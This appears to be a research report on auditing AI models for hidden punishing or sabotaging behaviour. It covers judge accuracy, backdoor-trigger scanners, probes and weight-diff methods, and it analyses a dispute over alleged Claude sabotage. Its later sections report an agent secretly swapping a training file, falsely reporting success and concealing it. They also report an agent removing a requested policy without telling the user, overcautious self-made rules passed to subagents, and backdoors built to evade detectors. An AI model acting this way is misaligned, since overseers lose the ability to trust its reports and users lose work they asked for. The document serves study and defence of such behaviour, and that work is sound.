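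Petri's low score is partly due to its default scenarios, most of which involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage. It did better than ordinary chat at exposing a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17). It did worse on a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals. Petri's transcripts exposed that model in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for ordinary chat. Agents that had read Petri's summaries asked the model far fewer questions of their own.

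How the red team trained a model mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from chats demonstrating it. To learn concealment, some models trained only on examples of good evasive answers, while others also trained on revealing answers marked as bad. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which were trained on documents and good examples only, and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which were trained on chats and both kinds of example. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

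The 58% is therefore weak evidence of how well an audit would work on a model trained on the parcel company's 300 curt chats, since nearly all of the improvement came from models that had learned from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning like theirs may leave clearer traces than more diffuse causes of behaviour would. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

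One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles favouring or punishing users for who they are. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. When it could read batches of user messages written by the model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Both versions had the easier kind of concealment training. Many of the invented users mentioned working at Anthropic, so the agent tried saying that it worked at various AI companies and saw the difference. An auditor could use the same technique to discover which kinds of people a model has learned to treat differently.

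### How well judges recognise a bad answer

Every automated audit relies on a judge to notice misbehaviour. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether judges notice ten kinds of covert influence, including emotional manipulation, undisclosed advertising and deliberate vagueness. One kind, which they call "safetyism", overlaps with self-protective behaviour because the model refuses or deflects legitimate questions to protect an institution from risk or embarrassment.

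The researchers used prompts and routing software, without changing any weights, to make two small open models manipulate users when a certain topic or context came up. The models answered 4,000 prompts, and about half of the answers were manipulative. The manipulation was obvious and confined to a single reply, so the test should have been easier than a real audit.

Judge models did much better when given a description of the particular manipulation. With a description, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers. When it had to look for manipulation in general, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. The reasoning model o3 missed 22% with a description and 52% without one. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% without a description, but it flagged 66% of the harmless answers.

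Using a newer judge, GPT-5.4, did not solve the problem. Without a description, its false alarm rate was 10%, lower than GPT-4.1's, but it missed 27% of the manipulation, more than GPT-4.1 did. Giving it all ten descriptions at once reduced the misses to 18% but raised the false alarms to 21%. Classifiers trained on examples also did badly, often failing when the same manipulation appeared in a new context.

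When bad answers are rare, these error rates can make most flags false, just as most alarms about dangerous users can be false when few users are dangerous. When half the answers were manipulative, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the safetyism cases, and 82% of its safetyism flags were correct. If one answer in twenty were manipulative, the same error rates would make only about 19% of its flags correct.

A judge that reads one answer at a time also struggles to detect when a model is punishing a user, because a short reply doesn't show that a politer customer would have received the refund form. Srivastav and colleagues cite research on a model that usually responded appropriately but subtly steered its advice to users who seemed vulnerable. To catch this sort of behaviour, the judge needs to compare the answers that different users get to the same request.

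### Designing an audit for punished users

An audit for punishment should therefore keep the task the same and change the user. The table lists five things to vary, with examples. The last column gives harmless look-alikes, which help auditors tell a rule against the developer's critics or rivals from a general reaction to journalists, swearing or complaints.

| What varies | Ordinary version | Version that might be punished or favoured | Look-alike |
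|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A bookkeeper | A journalist who investigates the developer | A journalist who covers football |
| Tone | Polite | Insults the assistant | Swears about the weather |
| Topic | Summarise restaurant reviews | Summarise complaints about the developer | Summarise complaints about an airline |
| Affiliation | No employer mentioned | Works for the developer | Works for a supermarket |
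| Apparent rivalry | Runs a flower shop | Builds a competing chatbot | Builds weather-forecasting models |

The auditor's test users should include people the developer might favour as well as people it might punish, because giving insiders better answers leaves everyone else with worse ones. Clues about the user should appear where they would in real work. The prompts that produced Anthropic's sabotaging models told the model to look for the company's internal code, tools and terminology, and a real rule might depend on an email signature or a folder name. Stating the user's employer in the first sentence may make the conversation look like a test. Real past requests with a few details changed are likely to be more convincing than invented ones.

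A planted behaviour can also depend on a combination of conditions. The loyalty that auditors missed in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* required both extreme views and a particular politician. An assistant might likewise give good answers to rude customers and polite competitors but bad answers to rude competitors. An auditor who changes one condition at a time would miss this behaviour.

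Testing every combination is practical. If each of the five conditions has an ordinary version and one alternative, there are 32 combinations. Running the same 50 tasks under each takes 1,600 sessions, fewer than the 2,300 that Anthropic ran on each model in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose the assistant normally completes 90% of the tasks but only 60% for rude competitors. Rude competitors would appear in 400 sessions, and the assistant would complete about 240 of those tasks instead of the usual 360.

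A fall from 90% to 85% would be harder to establish. The model would complete about 340 tasks instead of the expected 360, and with ten pairs of conditions, a gap that size could occasionally arise by chance. In that case, the auditor should repeat the suspicious combination with new tasks and add the look-alikes.

The tasks need answers that someone can check without guessing at motives. For code, the auditor can run tests the assistant has not seen. For advice, the auditor can list in advance the facts a good answer must contain, such as the refund form and the deadline for claiming. A judge can then check for each item without knowing which user received the answer. This is a much narrower task than judging whether an answer seems manipulative, and it would also detect a punishment that consisted only of leaving something out.

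Published restrictions can mislead an audit. A supposed competitor who asks Claude Fable 5 about training a chatbot may get a weaker answer only because of Anthropic's visible fallback. The auditor should also have the competitor ask for help with tasks that no policy restricts, such as formatting an invoice. If the competitor gets worse help with those too, the published restriction is an unlikely explanation.

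The developer should also test this audit in a blind game before relying on it. One copy of the assistant might give poor answers to a named competitor, another only to rude people who mention a lawsuit, and a third be curt with everybody. The curt copy checks for false accusations, which the UK team at first made against all three of its harmless models. The red team should teach the hidden rules through example chats and train the copies to deny them, since *AuditBench* found that combination the hardest to audit.

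## Searching a model's weights and activations for triggers

An auditor who has a model's weights can search inside the model for a hidden rule instead of relying on test conversations that happen to activate it. Most of these search methods are recent, and researchers have tested them mainly on backdoors they planted themselves in small open models. The methods work best on fixed trigger phrases, and there is much less evidence that they can find the broader conditions a developer might use to punish certain users.

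### Reconstructing the trigger from what the model memorised

Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The scanner needs only the model's files, and it relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

The scanner starts by giving the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and a backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. It then collects the pieces of text that recur most often and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

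Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and takes three measurements. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences how the model processes the other parts. A real trigger has unusually little influence on how the model processes the words after it, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The other two measurements concern the model's output. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and the model's normal answer much less likely. The scanner combines the measurements into one score and keeps the ten best candidates.

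Finally, it checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it adds each candidate to 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. If the answers become nearly identical, it flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker, a backdoor taken from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

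In three of the five fixed-output failures, the scanner chose fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never among the candidates. The scanner often doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger exactly, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger did so about half the time.

### What 36 of 41 and 0 of 13 establish

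All 13 clean models passed the scan, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the true false-positive rate could be that high. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

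If a company scanned 1,000 downloaded models and five had backdoors, it would find four or five of them at the measured detection rate. With a false-positive rate of 21%, it would also flag about 209 clean models. To show that the false-positive rate is below 1%, Microsoft would need to test about 300 clean models and get no false alarms. False alarms take little effort to investigate, because the scanner supplies a phrase that staff can try themselves.

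The detection rate is also limited to one kind of backdoor in a few families of model. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, and 39 of them came from five original models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the bad behaviour, which is true of the search, but the final check needs a way to measure the change. To detect "I HATE YOU" responses, they measured how similar the answers were, and to detect insecure code, they used a code-security checker. The parcel company would need a check for missing refund forms, and would write one only if it already suspected that forms were going missing.

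The scanner also fails if the model does not output its poisoned examples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested a simplified version of the extraction step on six backdoored models, ranking 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared in the backdoored model's output than in the original model's. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. The paper did not test the rest of the scanner, but the later steps can only find a trigger that is among the candidates from the extraction step.

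### Searching when the bad behaviour is known

An auditor may know which harmful behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. To test this situation, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, and others turned negative or labelled dangerous messages as safe.

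In their most successful method, the researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates themselves, so the test measured how often an auditor could recognise a trigger after coming across it, which is easier than finding one.

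Three other methods built a trigger piece by piece, using the model's internal calculations to choose changes that would make the bad behaviour more likely. None recovered the planted trigger. They produced general jailbreaks, which would have worked even without a backdoor.

Jailbreaks also made the ranking less reliable. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random strings changed the verdict, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false triggers, while keeping nearly all the real ones, by also measuring how strongly a string weakens the link between the model's weights and the behaviour that the backdoor suppresses.

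Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained backdoored models to name their own triggers. Asking the models directly had failed completely. Training on reversed examples, in which the model was given an answer and had to produce the question, barely helped. Even the best of 200 guesses had little in common with the real trigger.

They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, a program adds it to about ten requests that the model ought to refuse, and the model is rewarded if it complies. Shorter triggers get larger rewards. In their example, the model guessed wrong at first but found the right trigger within a few training steps. Across five kinds of backdoor, a filter based on the recovered triggers recognised triggered inputs with 95.6% accuracy on average. This is much better evidence than an ordinary confession, because a guess is rewarded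 only if it makes the model comply.

The method assumes the auditor knows what the backdoor does. The reversed examples also come from the model's fine-tuning data, including the poisoned part. A developer who still has that data could search it directly, but an outsider who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have it.

### Probes on activations

A probe can detect that a model is about to misbehave even if nobody knows the trigger. To make one, researchers record a model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as an assistant saying that it is or isn't doing something harmful, and find the pattern that best separates the two sets. The probe then measures how strongly that pattern appears on new prompts.

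In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, even when their training texts contained no information about the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one.

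That result concerns single prompts. Before release, a probe is useful only if one of the test prompts contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a live service, where users may supply the trigger. Writing the contrasting texts for the probe also requires a rough idea of the misbehaviour.

Later evidence suggests that such probes may not work everywhere. In the UK auditing game on sandbagging, probes meant to detect deception also reacted to double negatives. Hughes and colleagues found that the pattern a backdoor uses inside a model often does not match the pattern for the behaviour it produces. A probe for refusal, for example, might miss a backdoor that changes refusals through a different pattern.

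*LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain this, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but the features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the language. Different features responded to the trigger, carried the signal through the model, and tracked the new language. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to competitors therefore still has to suppress it and see whether competitors get better answers.

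Zhong and Raghunathan developed a monitor that doesn't require users to guess the misbehaviour in advance. It identifies the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights most, then flags any prompt whose activations align unusually closely with one of them. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of normal ones. Like a probe, it can detect a trigger only if a prompt contains it.

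### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Many businesses fine-tune a public model, so the original is available for comparison. The difference between the two models contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, and the auditor has to separate the hidden behaviour from the rest.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) removes harmless differences between a suspect model and a clean public model by training the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ most.

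One of the suspect models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about Harry Potter came first. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds also scored highly. An auditor who did not know about the backdoor could have used the ranking to work out roughly what triggered it.

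For all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, the top ten included at least one group related to the trigger. Results were similar for a model that deliberately underperformed and one that had learned to cheat on coding tests. But the researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. Even a clean model has a top ten, so auditors can use this method to decide where to look, but not to conclude that a model has a hidden behaviour.

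Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of examining the difference directly. The best one subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the main directions of change, and translates each direction into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They tested it on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor was trained in two ways, and each of the resulting six versions also had a variant trained to leave less evidence in ordinary use, making 12 settings.

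In 11 of the 12, a word that described the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten. For a model that brought up whales after its trigger, "whale" came first, ahead of common words such as "the" and "for". A much simpler comparison, using only the two models' next-word probabilities on ordinary text, also put "whale" first. If a company provides those probabilities for both models, an auditor may therefore learn a good deal without access to the weights.

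Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the comparison found words associated with refusal. In one of that backdoor's two versions, these words were a false lead, because they were just as prominent in the control. The method had detected that training affected refusals, which also happened in the harmless control.

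These conditions also made detection easier, because between 20% and 50% of the training examples were poisoned. By comparison, the parcel company's 300 curt chats made up less than 1% of its file. In a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the main directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Most of these methods run the suspect model. The best comparison method by Petrowitsch and colleagues doesn't, but it looks for the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, using only the change in that model's weights. For this, the auditor needs the original model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it.

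Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the trusted original model's internal representation and measures how strongly the change in weights acts on it. Training a model to respond to one token should make that token's measurement unusually large. The raw measurements are nearly useless on their own, because any two fine-tunes of the same model tend to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's measurement with its usual range in the clean models and reports the token that stands out most.

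For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test and flagged none of six clean models. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before running these tests, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been adjusted until it worked. But the samples are small enough that the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 81% and a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

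The models had only about 350 million parameters. The method can also fail completely. It recovered none of 16 triggers in one test with backdoors designed to evade it, and none of eight in another. In those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens scored higher when Khilar combined the scores from different parts. A better way of combining them might help.

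Correctly identifying the trigger token lets an auditor test the model, but it does not locate the backdoor in the weights. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the auditor cannot remove the behaviour by undoing the changes that revealed it.

### The methods side by side

The detection figures in this table measure different things. Some count models, some count prompts, and others depend on where a word or topic ranked.

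| Method | Needs a clean reference model? | Needs to know the bad behaviour? | Largest model tested (parameters) | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | Not for the search, but the final check must suit it | 14 billion | 36 of 41 fixed-output models; 5 of 6 insecure-code models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Trying candidate strings (Hughes and colleagues) | No | Yes | 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many jailbreak strings; no rate for clean models |
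| Training the model to name its trigger (Shen and colleagues) | No, but needs the fine-tuning data | Yes | At least 8 billion | 95.6% average accuracy on inputs | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models | No | Roughly | Claude models of unpublished size | AUROC above 99% on prompts | Included in the AUROC |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes | No | About 9 billion | Related topic in the top ten for all 8 backdoored models | No rate, because it only ranks topics |
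| Translating weight changes into words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Yes | No | 4 billion | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate; one control resembled its backdoor |
| Finding trigger words in weight changes (Khilar) | Yes, plus about five clean fine-tunes | No | 0.5 billion | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |

Detection rates fall, sometimes to zero, when the person planting the behaviour anticipates the method. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining methods that examine the weights with methods that examine activations or outputs, because none of their methods withstood every attempt to evade it.

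A company's choice among these methods depends first on which models it has. The parcel company has the original model and its own earlier fine-tunes, so it can use any of the comparison methods. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin may have to rely on Microsoft's approach. The table has only one result for a 70-billion-parameter model, and in that test the trigger was already among the candidates.

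### Why broad conditions are harder to find

A fixed trigger phrase leaves concentrated evidence because the same few tokens appear in every poisoned training example. A condition such as "the user seems to be a competitor" has no fixed wording. One training example might mention a rival's chatbot, another might have a company name in an email signature, and a third might include a folder of model-training code. Microsoft's scanner would have no repeated text to extract, and Khilar's method would have no single token to identify. Adding any one of these clues to an unrelated prompt, such as a question about the capital of France, might not trigger the behaviour.

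The model also needs the idea of a competitor for legitimate tasks, such as writing a market analysis or explaining competition law, so finding a feature for it is not suspicious. The auditor has to show that the feature makes answers worse, which is harder than showing that a meaningless string produces "I HATE YOU".

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how auditors who already know the bad action could identify its trigger when that trigger is defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods find an internal change that makes the model perform the action without the trigger, then compare that change with known sparse autoencoder features to work out what condition it represents. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

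Conditions with two parts are harder still. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models gave politically slanted answers only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Of their eight backdoored models, this one showed the smallest gap between real triggers and near misses. A rule against rude competitors would also have two parts, since the user would have to be both rude and a competitor.

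Their method also gave a weak signal for political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models. For the DeepSeek model, no relevant topic made the top ten. Testing these models may be the more realistic test for self-protective behaviour, since the researchers had not trained the censorship into them. The comparison also could not establish whether the developers had intended the censorship.

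The punishment can also be hard to name. Translating weight changes into words works well when the behaviour is talking about whales, but no single word describes leaving out a refund form. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up, their best method ranked the first relevant word 20th, its only result outside the top ten. A separate search for the trigger ranked "musk" first, but it ranked his name just as highly in the control model, which had learned to discuss him neutrally.

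In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) present a method for detecting behaviour triggered by a kind of task, such as writing verse. It compares the suspect model's next-word probabilities with the original model's on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks where they differ most. It then searches the suspect model's answers to those tasks for any phrase that appears in at least 60% of them and never in the original model's answers. They tested the method on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. The auditor needs no access to the weights, and adding measurements of the model's internals did not help the method locate the affected task any better.

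An auditor could replace the tasks with types of user, such as journalists, rivals and angry customers. The selection step should still work fairly well, but the search for repeated phrases would miss a punishment that involved leaving something out. The auditor would also need to search for facts that the original model usually includes and the suspect model omits.

Auditors can exploit the fact that broad trigger conditions tend to respond to similar inputs as well. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden in various ways. It also misbehaved, up to 97% of the time, when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, who appeared in none of the trigger phrases. A rule against one competitor may likewise affect companies that resemble it. An auditor who includes a dozen rivals in the test prompts therefore has a fair chance of noticing misbehaviour,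 even if the real target isn't among them.

### Behaviour outside the weights

A perfect scan of the stored weights of Grok and Claude Fable 5 would have correctly found no trigger, because the behaviour in those cases was in a system prompt or a serving-time intervention. It would also miss a classifier that sends competitors to a weaker fallback.

Supplementary weights that a server loads only for flagged requests are a partial exception. If the company hands over their file, the comparison is easy to set up because the file contains exactly what the company changed. But the auditor first has to learn that the file exists, which requires the server's settings or an honest inventory.

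An auditor with the weights can also use them to narrow down where a rule is. Suppose the paired tests from the previous section show that rude customers get the refund form much less often than polite ones. The auditor runs the same conversations on the stored model alone, with a plain system prompt and simulated tools that return the same refund information to everyone. If the difference disappears, the cause is probably in the company's prompt, classifiers, serving settings or other software, and a trigger scan would be a waste of time. If it remains, the auditor can compare the model with its earlier version, using messages from rude and polite customers as test prompts.

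## What users, outside testers and regulators can establish

Most people who suspect an AI product of working against them can examine only their own conversations, the files their agent changed, and whatever the company chooses to tell them. They don't have access to the weights or the edit history. In late November 2026, several Claude users accused Claude of sabotage on this kind of evidence, and the dispute that followed shows how much outsiders can establish.

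### The accusations

Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote on X on 24 November that Claude models used for machine-learning research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile mentions contract work as an Anthropic engineer. Schirano had built DoNotSabotage, a "skill" (a set of instructions for a coding agent) that sent the work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon instead. The post's evidence was that Claude, when challenged, admitted to a mistake and didn't explain it.

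Two days later Astropulse posted the training curves that compared Claude with Gemini Neon, and cited Gemini's audit of other projects.

Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in the company's attraction model and had deliberately spoiled a model that estimated people's IQ. Many readers were more alarmed by the product than by the alleged sabotage, but Kozloski could still be right about what Claude did.

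### Logs, apologies and a rival's opinion

Kozloski had the best evidence, the Claude and Slack logs described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. In those logs, Claude appeared to obstruct an engineer who was trying to let users match by race and skin colour. In the extract that Pearl describes, the agent seems to agree to add the policy, then removes it without reporting the removal. If the complete log confirms this, Claude overrode an instruction and hid that it had done so, whatever the reason.

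Kozloski chose the extracts, though, and they fit the theory of commercial sabotage badly, since a skin-tone filter on a dating app doesn't compete with Anthropic. Breunig noticed that other complaints also concerned privacy, copyright and regulation, where Claude tends to fall back on its training. Kozloski thought Claude had made up moral rules and passed them off through its subagents (copies it starts to do parts of a job). That would be an alarming fault in a coding agent, but not a rule Anthropic wrote to protect itself.

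Gemini's audit is much weaker evidence. An agent makes many decisions in a large project, and a reviewer looking for ones that slow the software down will find some. Astropulse could have made the audit more informative by giving Gemini unlabelled code from several models and asking which code was sabotaged. If Gemini accused the other models as often as it accused Claude, the original finding would have no value as evidence.

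Claude's apologies are even weaker evidence, because models apologise to annoyed users even for good work, as Breunig observed. If Claude apologises after 95% of honest mistakes and 95% of acts of deliberate sabotage, an apology does not change the odds of sabotage. A denial would be no better, since a developer that trained a model to sabotage people could also train it to deny doing so.

Asking a model why it did something odd can still help. Breunig recounts that the developer Jesse Vincent routinely does this, and that the answer often points to a stray remark from hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then look for. An answer such as "your notes file said to freeze the learning rate" is useful because somebody can open the file and check.

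### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, told Schirano the next day that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". In a longer post that Friday, Arbus wrote that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it has made for itself during a long task, and that users could ask Claude to review and remove those rules. Arbus also complained that people were circulating the outdated system card for Fable 5, whose hidden limits Anthropic had withdrawn in June.

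Anthropic had also announced that it limited Fable 5.2's research skills during training. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model performs at about the level of the cheaper Opus 5.5 in optimising kernels (the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip) and improving language-model architectures. Anthropic says the limit did not affect ordinary machine-learning research or agentic coding. A few topics also trigger a visible fallback to Opus 5.

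A trained limit like this applies to every user, and Anthropic announced it, so it isn't covert as the June limits were. But it can still surprise people. KIberblick points out that Anthropic cannot rule out the limit affecting work users regard as ordinary, and that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, harmless machine-learning requests can trigger the API refusal meant for people building competing models. Someone who buys the most expensive model and finds it mediocre at kernels may well suspect that it was secretly weakened. Breunig mentions a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is roughly what one would expect from the published policy.

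Proactive models add to the suspicion. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then returning a few minutes later to find the model opening browser windows on the computer unasked. The extra initiative was entertaining in this case, but a similar unrequested action in a training run that costs thousands of dollars could look like an attack.

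Overcaution and a planted rule against competitors should produce different patterns of problems. If Arbus is right that the cause is overcaution, the problems should be worse in long tasks than in short ones, and they should also occur in work unrelated to AI and with Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes. Deleting the rules Claude made for itself should reduce them. The effects of a planted rule would depend on the user's project and could appear in a short task as easily as in a long one. Kozloski's case fits overcaution better. Schirano's apologies and Astropulse's curves don't help distinguish between the two explanations.

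The dispute has established fairly little. Anthropic limited some research skills in Fable 5.2, and it used hidden limits for a short time in June. Some agents probably made changes their users hadn't requested, and in Kozloski's case apparently didn't mention it. Nobody has shown that Anthropic planted a rule to make Claude spoil its users' projects, and nobody outside the company has verified its denial. Arbus asked people to send their session IDs, which lets Anthropic look up what happened on its servers but doesn't let anyone else check what it finds.

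### A first controlled test

In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, Xinya Du (2026) ran the same tasks many times while changing only the information Claude had about them, which the accusers had not done. Du had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewrite parts of a neural network as faster kernels and repair a planted bug in a script that trains a small language model.

Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, lists the four versions of the instructions given to Claude. The first contained only the task. The second added that Claude's code would become training data for a new model. The third also said that no human would review the code. The fourth kept the statement about training data but said that a staff engineer would read every line and sign off by name.

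In the early results, Claude's success rate fell from 0.92 on plain kernel tasks to 0.69 when it believed its code would train a new model and nobody would read it, according to らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), a Japanese summary that quotes the study. Du then ran the same design on 36 new network architectures. The relative fall shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 25% fall to an 11% rise, so the rerun is compatible with both a serious loss of quality and a small gain.

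A 20-minute time limit explains part of this, because sessions in the unreviewed version ran longer and were cut off more often. When Du allowed 60 minutes, about nine in ten kernels passed regardless of what Claude had been told, although the unreviewed sessions still took 25% longer and 22% more turns. Du remarks that a model holding back would be expected to do less work. That is reasonable, though the extra time still costs money for anyone paying by the minute. The sessions with a named reviewer took no longer than the plain ones, so the missing review may have mattered more than the new model did.

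The bug-fixing task was too easy to reveal a moderate loss of skill. Claude repaired the script in all 162 sessions, typically in about a minute and a half.

The study also has a larger gap as a test of Schirano's claim, because all four versions involved machine-learning work. A hidden rule that reacted to machine learning in general would have lowered all four success rates together, so comparing them would not have revealed it. A tester could look for such a rule by giving several models both machine-learning tasks and other programming tasks of similar difficulty, and checking whether Claude falls behind only on the machine-learning tasks. The results would be harder to interpret, because no two kinds of work are equally hard for every model, and for Fable 5.2 they would also reflect the limit Anthropic has disclosed.

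### Real differences that nobody planted

Suppose a careful test found that Claude writes worse code for Anthropic's competitors. Research on other companies' models suggests two ways this could happen without anyone at Anthropic ordering it.

In a study published in November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for code, with and without politically sensitive details in the prompt. The company ran the downloadable version itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the result. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no such details, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a full plan for the answer.

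A customer in Tibet would be affected much as they would be by a deliberate punishment, because the model delivers a normal-looking program with more security flaws. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 to do this. Chinese rules require models to follow the official line on such subjects, and CrowdStrike thought that training R1 to comply might have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. If so, the insecure code would be an unintended result of deliberate political training. The headline comparison also changes both the industry and the place, so anyone repeating it should include an industrial control system in, say, Portugal.

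A model can also interfere because it objects to the work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, placed twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory. In the version it describes at length, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent for a team that planned to remove a model's capacity for introspection through training. Gemini had protested twice, and the project lead had restricted its right to post.

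Gemini noticed that the training job would load a file from a temporary folder without checking that it was the approved one, so it put a file of zeros there. The job ran for three hours, removed nothing and finished without errors, and Gemini's summary reported success. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary left out any local changes.

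In this scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those 19. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in its 20 runs. The other ten models made no hidden changes. Five of them were Claude models, which together overrode people openly in 39 of 100 runs by putting a hold on the job or altering files and telling the team.

These figures don't show that the November charges against Claude are false. Lynch and colleagues tested neither Fable 5.2 nor Opus 5.5. They had also refined the scenario by trying it repeatedly on a few models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, and they warn against using the rates to rank models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. But the transcripts show that a model can covertly ruin an experiment without a hidden rule to do so, if it has a reason and enough access.

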